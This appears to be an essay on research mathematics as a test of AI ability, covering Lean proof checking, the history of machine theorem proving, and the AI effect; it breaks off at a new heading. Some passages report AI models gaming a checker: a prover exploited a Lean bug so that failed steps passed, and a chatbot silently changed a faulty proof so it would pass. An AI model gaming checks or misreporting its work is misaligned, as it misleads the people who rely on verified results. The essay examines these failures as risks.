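# Research mathematics by language models as a measure of AI capability, and how the criteria for AI achievement have shifted

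## What counts as a mathematical result and as a changed test

Research mathematics is the work of answering precise questions that nobody has answered before. During the 2020s it became one of the main measures of what artificial intelligence can do. In about five years, language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, went from failing school word problems to proving famous conjectures. In November 2026 a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. People changed the tests they set for the models along the way, and there is disagreement over whether those changes were evasion or overdue corrections. Judging this takes some knowledge of how mathematicians come to accept a result and of the different reasons people drop a test.

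### Conjectures, proofs, counterexamples and open problems

A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but cannot yet prove. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves). For example, 10 = 3 + 7 and 28 = 5 + 23. The American Institute of Mathematics put it on a 2026 list of number theory problems that probably need new ideas.

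A proof settles a statement for every case at once. For example, two odd numbers always add up to an even number because each is twice a whole number plus 1, so their sum is (2a + 1) + (2b + 1) = 2(a + b + 1), which is twice a whole number.

Examples alone can mislead. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1681, which is 41 × 41. This counterexample refutes the guess that the formula always gives primes. A counterexample can also lie far beyond any search. One standard estimate of how many primes lie below a given number is never less than the true count for numbers up to 10¹⁹, yet, as plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?* notes, mathematicians have proved that the estimate falls below it near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶.

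An open problem is a precise question with no published answer. One example is whether every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 5, this gives 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The Collatz conjecture is that every number does reach 1, and ProofAtlas, a website where AI agents work on mathematics, still listed the full question as open in autumn 2026.

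The exact wording of a result matters. *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, announces a major breakthrough on Goldbach's conjecture in its title but describes a proof of a weaker statement. The weaker statement allows the two numbers being added to be any numbers with an odd number of prime factors, such as 8 = 2 × 2 × 2, rather than only primes. It would follow from Goldbach's conjecture but does not prove it.

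### How a result comes to be accepted

The oldest way to establish a mathematical result is for other experts to read the argument. This is slow and depends on trust, because no researcher can check everything a new paper relies on. Mathematicians therefore trust authors they know and journals they respect, a situation that the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* calls a "trust bottleneck". The mathematician Alex Kontorovich argues in *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) that AI makes the bottleneck worse. If a system produces 100 papers a day and 99 are correct, a reader has no easy way to find the incorrect one and cannot safely build on any of them before checking it.

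A journal sends a paper to referees, who judge whether the mathematics is correct and, separately, whether it is interesting. Some journals have rules for proofs that rest on computation. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) recounts that the *Annals of Mathematics* will consider such a proof if the theorem is exceptionally important. Referees must still be able to check the human part in the traditional way, and an interested person must be able to readily confirm that the code does what its authors claim.

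Computers can also do the checking, and *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) ranks the methods on a "trust spectrum". Testing a formula numerically at many points gives weak evidence. Manipulating the symbols with algebra software gives stronger evidence. A formal proof, written in a language that lets a computer check every step, ranks highest.

Another route comes afterwards, when other people use the result, find its mistakes, simplify it and teach it. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) describes a sequence in which a problem is solved, the solution is verified and explained, the community digests it, and the result finally enters the textbooks, often with a better proof than its first one. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) treats the routes as cumulative. It found no surviving substantive error in the main results of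 ten advances that OpenAI had published, but declined to conclude that people had independently reconstructed every written proof.

Some mathematical results can be checked much faster than others. When Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026, others had verified it by the next morning, according to Fortune (2026). Confirming a counterexample often takes only a calculation, while it may be years before anyone reads a long proof.

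### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is the most widely used language and checker for formal proofs. Leonardo de Moura began developing it at Microsoft in 2013 to prove computer code correct, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) recounts in *Navier-Stokes and Lean*. Its shared library, Mathlib, supplies definitions and theorems that new proofs can build on.

A person or a language model first writes the statement to prove, then a script of commands such as "simplify this expression" or "argue by induction". Lean expands the script into a complete proof object that spells out every inference, and a small program called the kernel checks that object and accepts or rejects it. In a proof that the sum of two odd numbers, 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, is even, the object contains the number a + b + 1 and the arithmetical steps showing that twice this number equals the sum. If a + b + 2 were put in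 its place, the kernel would reject the proof. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a teaching text from Peano Lab, describes this division between a tactic engine that proposes proofs and a kernel that accepts or rejects them. The software that searches for proofs can therefore be large, complex or even unreliable, because the kernel checks whatever it produces.

Lean's reference manual gives three standard axioms as starting assumptions: statements that imply each other count as equal, a proof may pick an element from any collection known to be non-empty, and a proof may treat objects grouped together by some relation as equal. Users can add more axioms, but Lean's chapter on axioms warns that anything can be proved from a false one. Lean therefore has a command that prints every axiom a theorem depends on. The printout also shows whether the theorem relies on "sorry", the keyword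 that marks a gap in a proof.

The kernel is software and has had faults. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that exploited a kernel bug, and Lean accepted it with no gap marked. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a plainly false statement. The developers say they posted a fix within an hour of the report, in an account quoted by the forum user skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean FRO's release note, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), reports that the exploit also worked against Comparator, the strictest of the recommended checking tools.

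One defence is to run several kernels written by different people. Lean (2026) hosts a public arena for them, since a disagreement between two kernels reveals a bug that running either one alone would miss. Kumar's trick did not work on nanoda, an independent checker, though nanoda had a separate bug that the same file could exploit. Another defence is human review. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* says that anyone who reviewed Kumar's file could find the cheat, but it also records a wager that within a year some false proof will get past both human and AI reviewers.

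### What a passing check leaves open

In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a Lean forum discussion begun by Rute (2025), Boris Alexeev, who has used AI to settle open problems, said that the bigger danger for people who are not trying to cheat is proving the wrong statement. The kernel establishes that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that it means the same as the problem mathematicians intended, which is the question of statement fidelity.

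The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* points out that anyone can write the statement 2 + 2 = 5 in Lean and name it without proving anything, or prove a complicated formula named "TheRiemannHypothesis" that has little to do with the Riemann hypothesis. Honest mistakes are harder to spot. Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a formula copied faithfully from a textbook can mean something different in Lean.

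Formal statements that don't match the intended problem are common. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes an open collection of 7,559 mathematical statements written in Lean, 1,642 of them open conjectures. Contributors have corrected 291 unfaithful formalisations in the collection. Some of the faults were in the original problems. For example, one question posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős needed several extra conditions to match what he presumably meant.

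Checking fidelity is much less work than checking a proof, because a reader needs to inspect only the definitions, the axioms and the statement. But a machine can't do it alone, for a reason that *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) adapts from James Fetzer's 1980s argument about computer programs. To check mechanically that a formal statement matches an informal question, one needs a formal version of the question, which must itself be checked for fidelity. The same problem recurs until a person judges that a formula means what the mathematicians meant.

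The argument seems right, but people can still make the judgement well by writing and vetting the statement before anyone has a proof to promote. *Formal Conjectures* became a reference for the Jacobian counterexample because it already contained the statement that the formal proof had to match.

A passing check also doesn't show that the written argument is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked a chatbot to put a false proof of a true statement into Lean. The statement was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and this product equals −1. The chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and returned a proof that passed.

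Mathematicians can also accept a proof that nobody understands. When Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* predicted that mathematicians would accept it as valid once experts had verified the code, even before anyone fully understood it. Tao had argued in August that a proof no human can properly explain is incomplete even if a computer has verified it. These positions conflict less than they appear to, because Quanta was describing when people would believe the theorem and Tao was describing when a proof deserves publication. Anyone asking whether an AI result "counts" therefore has to specify whether they mean that people believe it or that it deserves publication.

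### Language models, agents and checkable answers

A language model is a neural network, a very large adjustable mathematical function, trained to predict text. Developers usually train it further by rewarding correct answers. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program grades them, and the training adjusts the network to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, such as a search engine or Lean, so it can work on one task for hours or days.

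Mathematics suits this training because programs can do the marking. A program can compare a thousand numerical answers with the right ones in moments, and Lean can check a thousand proofs without a human marker. Judging a thousand essays takes people and time, and the people will disagree. Automatic checking also helps after training. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that someone reading a formal proof written by an unsupervised model needs to trust only the checker.

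A model rewarded for any proof that passes the checker may learn to exploit the checker's faults. In April 2025 Wang Jingting noticed that some published proofs by DeepSeek-Prover V2, a Chinese model trained to write Lean, relied on a bug in an old version of Lean that let a failed step through with a hidden gap. Niels Voss noted in the discussion Rute began that a list of the axioms used would have exposed the gap. Lean's manual now advises treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the same suspicion as deliberately misleading ones.

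### Three cases of a dropped test

A prior criterion is a test of achievement stated publicly before the result that meets it. The timing matters because anyone who already knows the result can design a test so that the result passes or fails.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. It is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. MiniF2F, a collection of formal problems at school-competition level, is now saturated. *Formal Conjectures* reports that leading systems solve over 99% of it. Researchers need harder problems to compare those systems, but switching to them doesn't discredit their earlier results. The dispute begins when somebody denies that passing the old test showed what people had said it would show, and there are three cases to distinguish.

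Moving the goalposts means replacing a test after a system has met it, without showing any fault in the test. Suppose a professor writes in 2023 that a program will have shown real mathematical ability once it proves a theorem good enough for a certain journal. In 2026 a program does so, and the professor now asks for a theorem good enough for a better journal, without explaining why the first test was a poor one. The new demand may be worth making, but the program has still met the old one. A related habit, the AI effect, is to stop counting an ability as intelligence once machines have it.

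In the second case, how the system passed the test shows that the test did not measure the intended ability. Suppose a teacher learns that a pupil who got full marks in arithmetic had seen the answer key, and the pupil then fails new questions of the same kind. Dropping the first score is a justified correction. The equivalent for language models is contamination, in which a test's questions or answers appear in the training data or in search results.

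*Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines construct validity, a term from psychology, as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. A test can lack construct validity even if none of its questions have leaked. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found that accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark meant to measure social bias, ranks models more like reasoning benchmarks do than like other bias benchmarks do. Anyone who objects to a test on these grounds needs evidence, and the objection fails if the model also does well on new questions.

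In the third case, the test was only one of several criteria already on record, and the others remain unmet. A learner driver who passes the written exam still has to pass the road test, and an examiner who requires it has not changed the criteria. Mathematics has long had several aims. Tao lists solving problems, developing theories and training the next generation among them, and quotes William Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that mathematicians should measure their success by whether their work helps people understand mathematics. Someone who asks in 2026 whether an AI proof brings understanding is therefore applying a criterion that was already on record in 1994.

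Tao's own account reveals a weakness in this defence. Of the five stages in his chain, only solving problems was ever an explicit goal of the community. The others stayed implicit because progress on one stage usually brought progress on the rest. A criterion that a few people wrote down but hardly anyone applied supports the defence less than one that decided prizes and jobs. So it matters how much a criterion influenced decisions before machines came close to meeting it, as well as whether it was already in print.

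To sort a particular change into one of these cases, we need a dated record of who held the criterion, when and in what words it was stated, what met it, and what that person asked for next. The record also has to include failures and human help. Tao complains that companies announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the number of attempts and the amount of human assistance. The two most important figures are the success rate and autonomy. The success rate is the number of problems solved divided by the number attempted, including attempts that failed and were never published. Autonomy is the share of the work, from choosing the problem to finishing the proof, that the system did without human mathematical help.

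It matters who proposed each test, because different critics may set different standards. If one mathematician asked for a competition medal in 2022 and another asks for a new theory in 2026, the second request does not show that the first mathematician changed their standard.

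## Theorems proved by machines before language models

The earliest dated criterion for a mathematical machine comes from Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), their joint address that Simon gave to operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, made four predictions for the next ten years. One was that "a digital computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" (reprinted in Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). The others concerned chess, music and psychology.

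The ten years passed without such a theorem. The closest case, which Beeson describes in *The Mechanization of Mathematics*, came in 1966. A person guiding an interactive program called SAM towards a known theorem noticed that an equation the program had derived led directly to the answer to a related open question.

Simon and Newell also did not say who would judge whether a theorem was important, and "discover" could mean only finding a proof or also coming up with the statement. Both points mattered later, when people asked whether a program had met the criterion.

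### The Logic Theorist

Simon and Newell had some grounds for confidence. With the programmer J. C. Shaw, they had created the Logic Theorist, which many historians count as the first AI program. In January 1956 Simon told a class that he and Newell had "invented a thinking machine" over Christmas, though it then existed only on paper. In *Executable Archaeology*, Shrager (2026) describes how family members and students acted out parts of the program by hand, and dates its first runs on a computer to late 1956 and early 1957.

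The program tried to prove theorems from chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell derived mathematics from logic. These theorems concern only the logic of words such as "not", "or" and "implies". The program searched for an axiom or an earlier theorem that it could turn into the theorem to be proved by replacing letters or swapping equivalent expressions. If that failed, it looked for a statement that would imply the theorem and tried to prove that instead.

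Theorem 2.01, for example, is that if P implies not-P, then not-P. The program started from the axiom "(A or A) implies A" and substituted not-P for A, which gives "(not-P or not-P) implies not-P". *Principia* defines "P implies Q" as "not-P or Q", so "not-P or not-P" means "P implies not-P", and replacing the first with the second gives the theorem.

In the 1957 runs the program proved 38 of the chapter's first 52 theorems. Its proof of theorem 2.85 was shorter than the one in the book. The theorem states that if "P or Q" implies "P or R", then either P is true or Q implies R. According to BRACERS (2004), the catalogue of Russell's letters, Russell wrote to Simon in November 1956 that he was willing to believe that "everything in deductive logic can be done by a machine". An entry for September 1957 in BRACERS (2011) records his delight at the program. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, however,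 rejected a paper that presented the new proof and listed the program as an author.

The logician Hao Wang made the sharpest criticism. In the summer of 1958 he wrote a rival program at IBM, and he reported the results in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960). The program removed the logical words from a formula one at a time until only letters remained, then checked whether the same letter stood on both sides of the arrow, rather than searching for a clever route. For example, theorem 2.45 states that "not (P or Q)" implies "not P". Moving each negated part to the other side turns this into "P implies (P or Q)". Splitting up the "or" leaves P on the left and P and Q on the right. The theorem holds because P is on both sides.

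The Logic Theorist took 12 minutes to prove that theorem, and Wang's program took about 3 seconds. Wang's program proved all of the more than 200 theorems in the book's first five chapters in under three minutes, not counting the time for reading and printing. Some of the difference came from hardware, since Wang used an IBM 704 and the Logic Theorist ran on RAND's JOHNNIAC. But the Logic Theorist had also failed to prove 14 of the 52 theorems, and a faster computer would not have been enough for all of them, because the program's makers knew of one it could never prove.

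Newell, Shaw and Simon could fairly reply that they wanted to model how people solve problems, and a slow program that searches for a proof may be more informative about that than a fast one that follows a set procedure. But the Logic Theorist's score lost most of its value as evidence of mathematical ability. History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program* credits the program with proving theorems "as well as a talented mathematician", which is hard to defend when a routine procedure can get a perfect score on the same test. Wang had shown that the test was flawed, so dropping it was justified.

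Shrager transcribed a 1963 version of the program's code and ran it on a laptop, where it proved 16 of 23 theorems in a few seconds.

### Gelernter's geometry program

In 1959 Herbert Gelernter of IBM described a program that proved theorems of school geometry. Like the Logic Theorist, it worked backwards from the statement to be proved. It also stored a diagram as a set of coordinates. If a possible intermediate step was false in the diagram, for example because it required two unequal angles to be equal, the program dropped that step without trying to prove it.

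The program became famous for a proof of the fifth proposition of Euclid's *Elements*, which states that in an isosceles triangle, one with two equal sides, the angles opposite those sides are also equal. Euclid extended the two sides and drew further lines to make additional triangles. ThatsMaths' *Pons Asinorum* (2012) calls this proof "quite complicated" and gives the easier one that schools came to prefer, which bisects the angle at the top and shows that the two halves of the triangle match. Unlike both of these, the proof credited to the program adds no lines to the figure.

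In triangle ABC, sides AB and AC are equal. We can compare the triangle with a second copy of itself, reading the copy's corners in the order A, C, B. Side AB then corresponds to AC, and AC to AB, so both pairs of sides are equal. The angle at A corresponds to itself. Two triangles that agree in two sides and the angle between them agree in all their sides and angles, so the angle at B equals the corresponding angle in the copy, which is the angle at C.

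It can feel like a trick because people expect a comparison of two triangles to involve two different ones, but the rule doesn't require that.

Pappus of Alexandria gave this proof in the fourth century, though a writer quoted in *From Pappus to today* (Deakin, 1990) called it a "simple, new proof" and wondered why none of the millions of children who learned the usual one had found it. The machine's credit for the proof is also doubtful. Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, recalled finding it in 1956, before Gelernter's program existed, by working through on paper what a geometry program would do. He did not know about Pappus's proof at the time.

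The story is still some evidence that a mechanical search could find something trained people tend to miss, though this falls well short of showing originality. A procedure that compares the triangles already in the figure before drawing new lines will find Pappus's proof early, whether a person or a computer follows it, and generations of teachers had overlooked that proof.

### The four-colour theorem and Tymoczko's objection

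The four-colour theorem is that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Francis Guthrie raised the question in 1852 while colouring the counties of England. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved the theorem in 1976. *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (Wilson, 2016) calls theirs "a controversial proof".

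The strategy was older than computers. If some maps needed five colours, there would be a smallest such map. Suppose it contained a country with only three neighbours. Without that country, the map would be smaller, so four colours would be enough. The three neighbours would use at most three of them, leaving a colour for the missing country. So the smallest five-colour map cannot contain a country with three neighbours. Appel and Haken listed more complicated patterns, 1,476 by Beeson's count, and any smallest five-colour map would have to contain at least one of them. The computer then checked that none of them could occur in such a map, so no map needs five colours.

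This proof counts for little as a measure of machine ability. Beeson says it did not fulfil Simon's prediction, because the computer only checked the cases that people had reduced the problem to. The proof was important because of the argument over whether to accept it. The journal's editors had someone write an independent program to check the result.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko gave the objection its best-known form in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979). He held that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can read all of it and check each step. The computer's part of the proof was too long for anyone to do this. People believed that part because they trusted the machine and its program, and their evidence for that trust was empirical, as in physics. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who accepts the theorem has changed what "proof" means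 and has let experiments into mathematics, but he did not conclude that the theorem was false or that mathematicians should reject it.

Tymoczko supported this with a story about a brilliant Martian mathematician called Simon. Simon proves many results in the ordinary way, then starts to announce others whose proofs are too long for anyone to follow. The Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer had the same form, although people have better grounds for trusting computers.

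Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people find out whether they have a proof, not part of what makes something a proof. On this view, a computer is a new way of checking proofs and does not change what "proof" means. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied the same year that ordinary proofs also rest on experience. Anyone who does a long calculation by hand trusts that they copied the figures correctly, and a reader who skips the calculation trusts the author. If such trust makes a proof experimental, mathematics had experimental proofs long before 1976.

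Teller seems right about what a proof is, but that doesn't refute Tymoczko's account of how people came to believe this one. Later work reduced what they had to take on trust. In *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, Thomas describes a new proof that he and three colleagues built on a shorter list of 633 patterns. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in Coq, a checker similar to Lean. The case-checking was still too long for a person to survey.

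Mathematicians also complained that the proof taught them nothing. *In response* (Wos, 1993) reproduces a July 1991 *New York Times* article in which Gina Kolata reported that the proof had revealed no deep truths and supplied no techniques for other problems. Fan Chung, who edited the *Journal of Graph Theory*, said that many people "just reject the proof outright". Kolata added that many mathematicians would not consider a problem solved until a single person could go through its proof line by line and understand it.

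Larry Wos, who worked on automated reasoning at Argonne National Laboratory, objected that Kolata had overlooked programs that reason in logical steps. One of them, Otter, had taken under 16 minutes in a single run to prove 68 theorems suggested by the logician Dana Scott. A person could follow its proofs, but it had not yet settled a question as well known as the four-colour problem.

### EQP and the Robbins conjecture

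Five years later another Argonne program came closer. Boolean algebra is the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In the 1930s Herbert Robbins conjectured that three equations are enough to produce all its laws. Two of them say that the order and grouping of a sum make no difference. The third is

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x.

If + means "or" and n means "not", this equation means that x is true exactly when "x or y" and "x or not y" are both true, which is correct in ordinary logic. Robbins could not prove that every system obeying the three equations also obeys the other laws of ordinary logic, such as n(n(x)) = x, and neither could the logician Alfred Tarski or his students.

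People had already done part of the work. According to *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (McCune, 1996), Steve Winker had shown by hand in the early 1980s that it would be enough to find two elements C and D with n(C + D) = n(C). William McCune therefore gave the program, EQP, the Robbins equation and the assumption that no such pair exists, and had it search for a contradiction.

EQP searched by combining equations. It substituted expressions for the letters in one equation until one side matched part of another, then replaced that part with the other side. It could then use each new equation in further steps. EQP was built to treat x + y and y + x as the same expression, which saved it from deriving endless rearrangements, and McCune limited how large an expression could grow. The successful search took about eight days and 30 megabytes of memory. It ended on 10 October 1996 with a fifteen-line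 proof, which, according to Beeson, nobody noticed until a day later.

EQP could not write out every inference, so McCune used its proof to guide Otter to a fully detailed one. A very simple separate program, much like Lean's kernel, then checked the detailed proof.

The program had limited autonomy. Marciszewski (1997), in *Introductory Comment to Pages concerning the Solution of Robbins Problem*, quotes McCune's statement that the solution was not a matter of "giving the conjecture and pushing a button". McCune made many runs, looked at the output and adjusted the search settings before several searches succeeded.

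The *New York Times* reported the result on its front page on 10 December under the headline "Computer Math Proof Shows Reasoning Power", and said that people would have called the proof creative if a human had thought of it. Beeson declares that Simon's prediction came true that day, thirty years late, but he paraphrases the prediction as proving "new mathematical theorems", omitting the words "discover" and "important". It is less clear whether the result fulfills the prediction as originally worded. EQP certainly proved something new, which highly able mathematicians had tried and failed to prove, but it did not come up with the statement, and the theorem's importance is debatable. Argonne National Laboratory's *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times* says that the theorem has a few theoretical applications and no known practical ones.

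### What critics said about EQP

Burkhead (1996) raised that last point on the day of the *Times* story, in *breakthrough in AI*, a post to an internet mailing list. He remarked that somebody had given the program its conjecture, and that a theorem about Boolean algebra differs from one about complex analysis. People had also chosen the problem in every earlier case, including the theorems from *Principia*, the geometry exercises and the map problem. If "discover" in the 1957 prediction covered the statement as well as the proof, Burkhead was applying a criterion almost forty years old. But Simon also spoke in that address of programs that "discover proofs", so it is at least as natural to read the prediction as covering only the proof.

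A different complaint was that the machines only searched. Six days after the story, Dubuque (1996), in *brute-force vs. intuition*, reposted an older essay, commenting that nothing new needed saying, even in light of the Robbins proof. The essay argued that brute-force methods give no insight into why a theorem is true, and that the four-colour proof had added "merely a single bit of information" to mathematics. This criticism fits the four-colour proof better than EQP's. A person could check EQP's chain of deductions line by line, which met much of the demand Kolata had reported in 1991. But checking each line is easier than understanding the idea behind the proof, and Louis Kauffman had to devise a new notation in *The Robbins problem* to show that people could fill in the proof and understand it.

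The objection that a machine merely combines what it is given is older than computers. Beeson quotes Henri Poincaré, who in 1908 mocked the idea of a machine that takes in axioms and puts out theorems, like the legendary machine in Chicago that turned live pigs into sausages. EQP did work by combining equations, but every formal proof combines axioms and rules, including Whitehead and Russell's, so the objection needs a further claim about how people find the right combination. Lack of surveyability was a more specific fault, which EQP avoided.

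Critics rarely said what a machine would have to do to satisfy them. Dubuque came close to doing so by naming a theorem of Nathan Jacobson's about when the order of multiplication doesn't matter in an algebraic system. Existing provers could prove it for small exponents, but specialists thought the general case was far out of reach. Beeson, writing in the early 2000s, counted fewer than 100 theorems first proved by a computer, and judged that a machine's five-hundred-page proof of a famous open question was "not imminent".

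## How passed tests of intelligence were judged: chess, Go and the Turing test

Before the Logic Theorist had proved anything, people were already predicting what machines would never do. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) listed some of their predictions in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, including that no machine would ever be kind, have a sense of humour, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream, learn from experience, use words properly or do something really new.

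Turing remarked that people seldom offered support for such claims, and suggested that the claims came from experience. Someone who has seen thousands of machines, each built for one narrow job and useless for any other, concludes that all machines must be like that. Turing compared this to English children deciding that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

Turing also doubted that building the machine would end the argument. He wrote that explaining how a machine could do something it was supposedly incapable of would not impress people much, because they would think the mechanical method "really rather base". No machine could meet this objection, because every machine's method is mechanical.

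In an unpublished 1948 report, quoted in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025), Turing wrote that whether we see intelligence in something depends partly on our own state of mind and training. One person may therefore consider an object intelligent while another, who has found out the rules of its behaviour, does not. Gonçalves thinks this is one reason Turing wanted ordinary people rather than experts to judge machines.

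### Lady Lovelace's objection

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer planned by Charles Babbage, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that her remark reflected the evidence she had and did not rule out a later machine that could learn. Turing then asked how people can be certain that their own original work did not come from what they had been taught or from following well-known principles.

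Another version of the objection is that a machine can never surprise us. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, because he had not calculated carefully enough what they would do. He blamed the objection on the false assumption that a mind knows all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns the fact.

This reply matters more for mathematics than for most subjects, because much of a mathematician's work is finding out which statements follow from the axioms. McCune knew the equations he gave EQP without knowing whether it would find a proof. But the reply doesn't cover the choice of which consequences are worth looking for, and McCune had made that choice.

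### Chess before Deep Blue

Gonçalves writes that Turing was at first content to use chess as a test of machine intelligence. In the second half of 1949, critics including the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi objected that chess was unimpressive because it followed fixed rules. They demanded mastery of language instead, and Turing built his test around that demand. Anyone who called chess too rule-bound in 1997 may therefore have been repeating an objection made almost fifty years earlier, before any computer could play well.

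Douglas Hofstadter expected much more of a chess champion. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, his popular 1979 book about minds and formal systems, he predicted that programs might come to beat anyone at chess, but that they would "not be exclusively chess programs" (quoted in Davis, *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*). They would have general intelligence and be as temperamental as people, and one might turn down a game because it was bored and wanted to talk about poetry. Hofstadter argued that real intelligence depends on being able to "jump out of the system", which means stopping to look at the activity from outside.

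Hofstadter labelled this speculation, but it still implies that any program able to beat anyone at chess has general intelligence.

Before Deep Blue, experts did not agree on how good chess computers would become. The chess master David Levy bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years, and won. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel of experts at a 1984 computing conference could not agree on whether a computer would ever defeat the best human player. Two programs from Carnegie Mellon University beat respected grandmasters in 1989, and IBM began developing Deep Blue late that year.

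Deep Blue chose its moves by search. It examined its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those replies, and so on along millions of branching lines. It scored the positions it reached and picked the move that led to the best score against the best defence. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, beat it in 1996 but lost a six-game rematch in 1997, resigning the final game after 19 moves.

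### Whether critics were right to drop chess

Hofstadter's criterion implied that Deep Blue had general intelligence. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, pointed out after the first match that it could do little besides play chess. It could not answer the question "What is checkmate?" or say whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one (it won't, because bishops move diagonally).

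Davis named abilities that anyone would expect a chess champion to have and pointed out that Deep Blue lacked them. This is a much better argument than calling its method base. Knowing how Deep Blue worked was relevant because it let people predict those failures.

Davis had a weaker case for claiming that the first match had proved Hofstadter "profoundly right" about something deeper, the power of abstraction. Davis argued that Kasparov had used this power to win, by stepping back from the game and working out where the program was weak. Davis added that the point would still hold even if a later program overcame this strategy. Davis said so before Deep Blue won the rematch, so it was not a change of position after the fact. But the first match could not have tested Davis's view if a win for Kasparov supported it and a loss would not have counted against it.

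Kasparov later wrote that Deep Blue was intelligent only in the way a programmable alarm clock is, though losing to a $10 million alarm clock had not made him feel any better. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord's 1998 article "Chess Is Too Easy" argued, according to the Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue*, that computers might one day beat grandmasters regularly but would never match their creators' intellect, which is another prediction of the kind Turing collected.

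In Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, Hofstadter says Deep Blue "plays very good chess—so what?" He objected that nobody had learned anything from it about how people play. In 1979 he had asked a different question, what a champion program would have to be able to do. But his interest in human thought seems to be an old one, since he distanced himself from AI research early on because it neglected such questions. So it would be unfair to say he changed his criterion after the fact, though his forecast about what chess requires was still wrong.

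*Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) describes how people treated chess as a good measure of intelligence until programs could beat the masters "mindlessly", and then largely stopped using it as one. Some see bias in this change, but the scholar Mihai Nadin argued in 2023 that reclassifying a task in this way can reflect a real conceptual distinction.

Until the 1990s, everyone who played chess at world-championship level was a person who could also hold a conversation, learn a language and plan a journey, so great skill at chess looked like a sign of wide abilities. The case for dropping chess as a test is that Deep Blue played at that level without any of those other abilities, which showed that a machine can play superbly without general intelligence.

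This seems justified, but people who make the argument have to give up the theory that made chess look like a good test, and have to be somewhat less confident about what the next test requires. Chess needed no general intelligence, but that isn't evidence that conversation or research mathematics needs none.

### The AI effect, from Tesler's joke to Go

Several well-known sayings describe the habit of discounting whatever machines can do. *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, which also contained the chess forecast, credits the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the line "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". The roboticist Rodney Brooks said in *Wired* in 2002 that people who understand how a system works tend to call it "just computation". Turing had made a similar point in 1948.

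In *Machines Who Think* (2004), Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, described an "odd paradox" in which other fields absorb the successes of AI and AI researchers keep only the problems they have not solved. This can happen without any prejudice against AI. For example, a company may stop calling the software it sells AI without anyone doubting that it can read printed text.

The board game Go has far more possible moves than chess, too many for Deep Blue's kind of search. DeepMind's program AlphaGo combined search with neural networks that had learned from games, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin noticed that people who discussed such milestones often sounded defensive and turned to what AI could not yet do. Monin recalled a refrain that each advance was "just mimicry and pattern matching" (Simmons, 2023, *In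 an Age of Ubiquitous AI*).

Davis's complaint about Deep Blue had been nearly the opposite, that it had no concept of patterns such as forks and gambits. Different people may have made the two complaints, so the contrast does not show that anyone was inconsistent. The objection that Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess applied equally to AlphaGo, which could only play Go.

### Experiments on the AI effect

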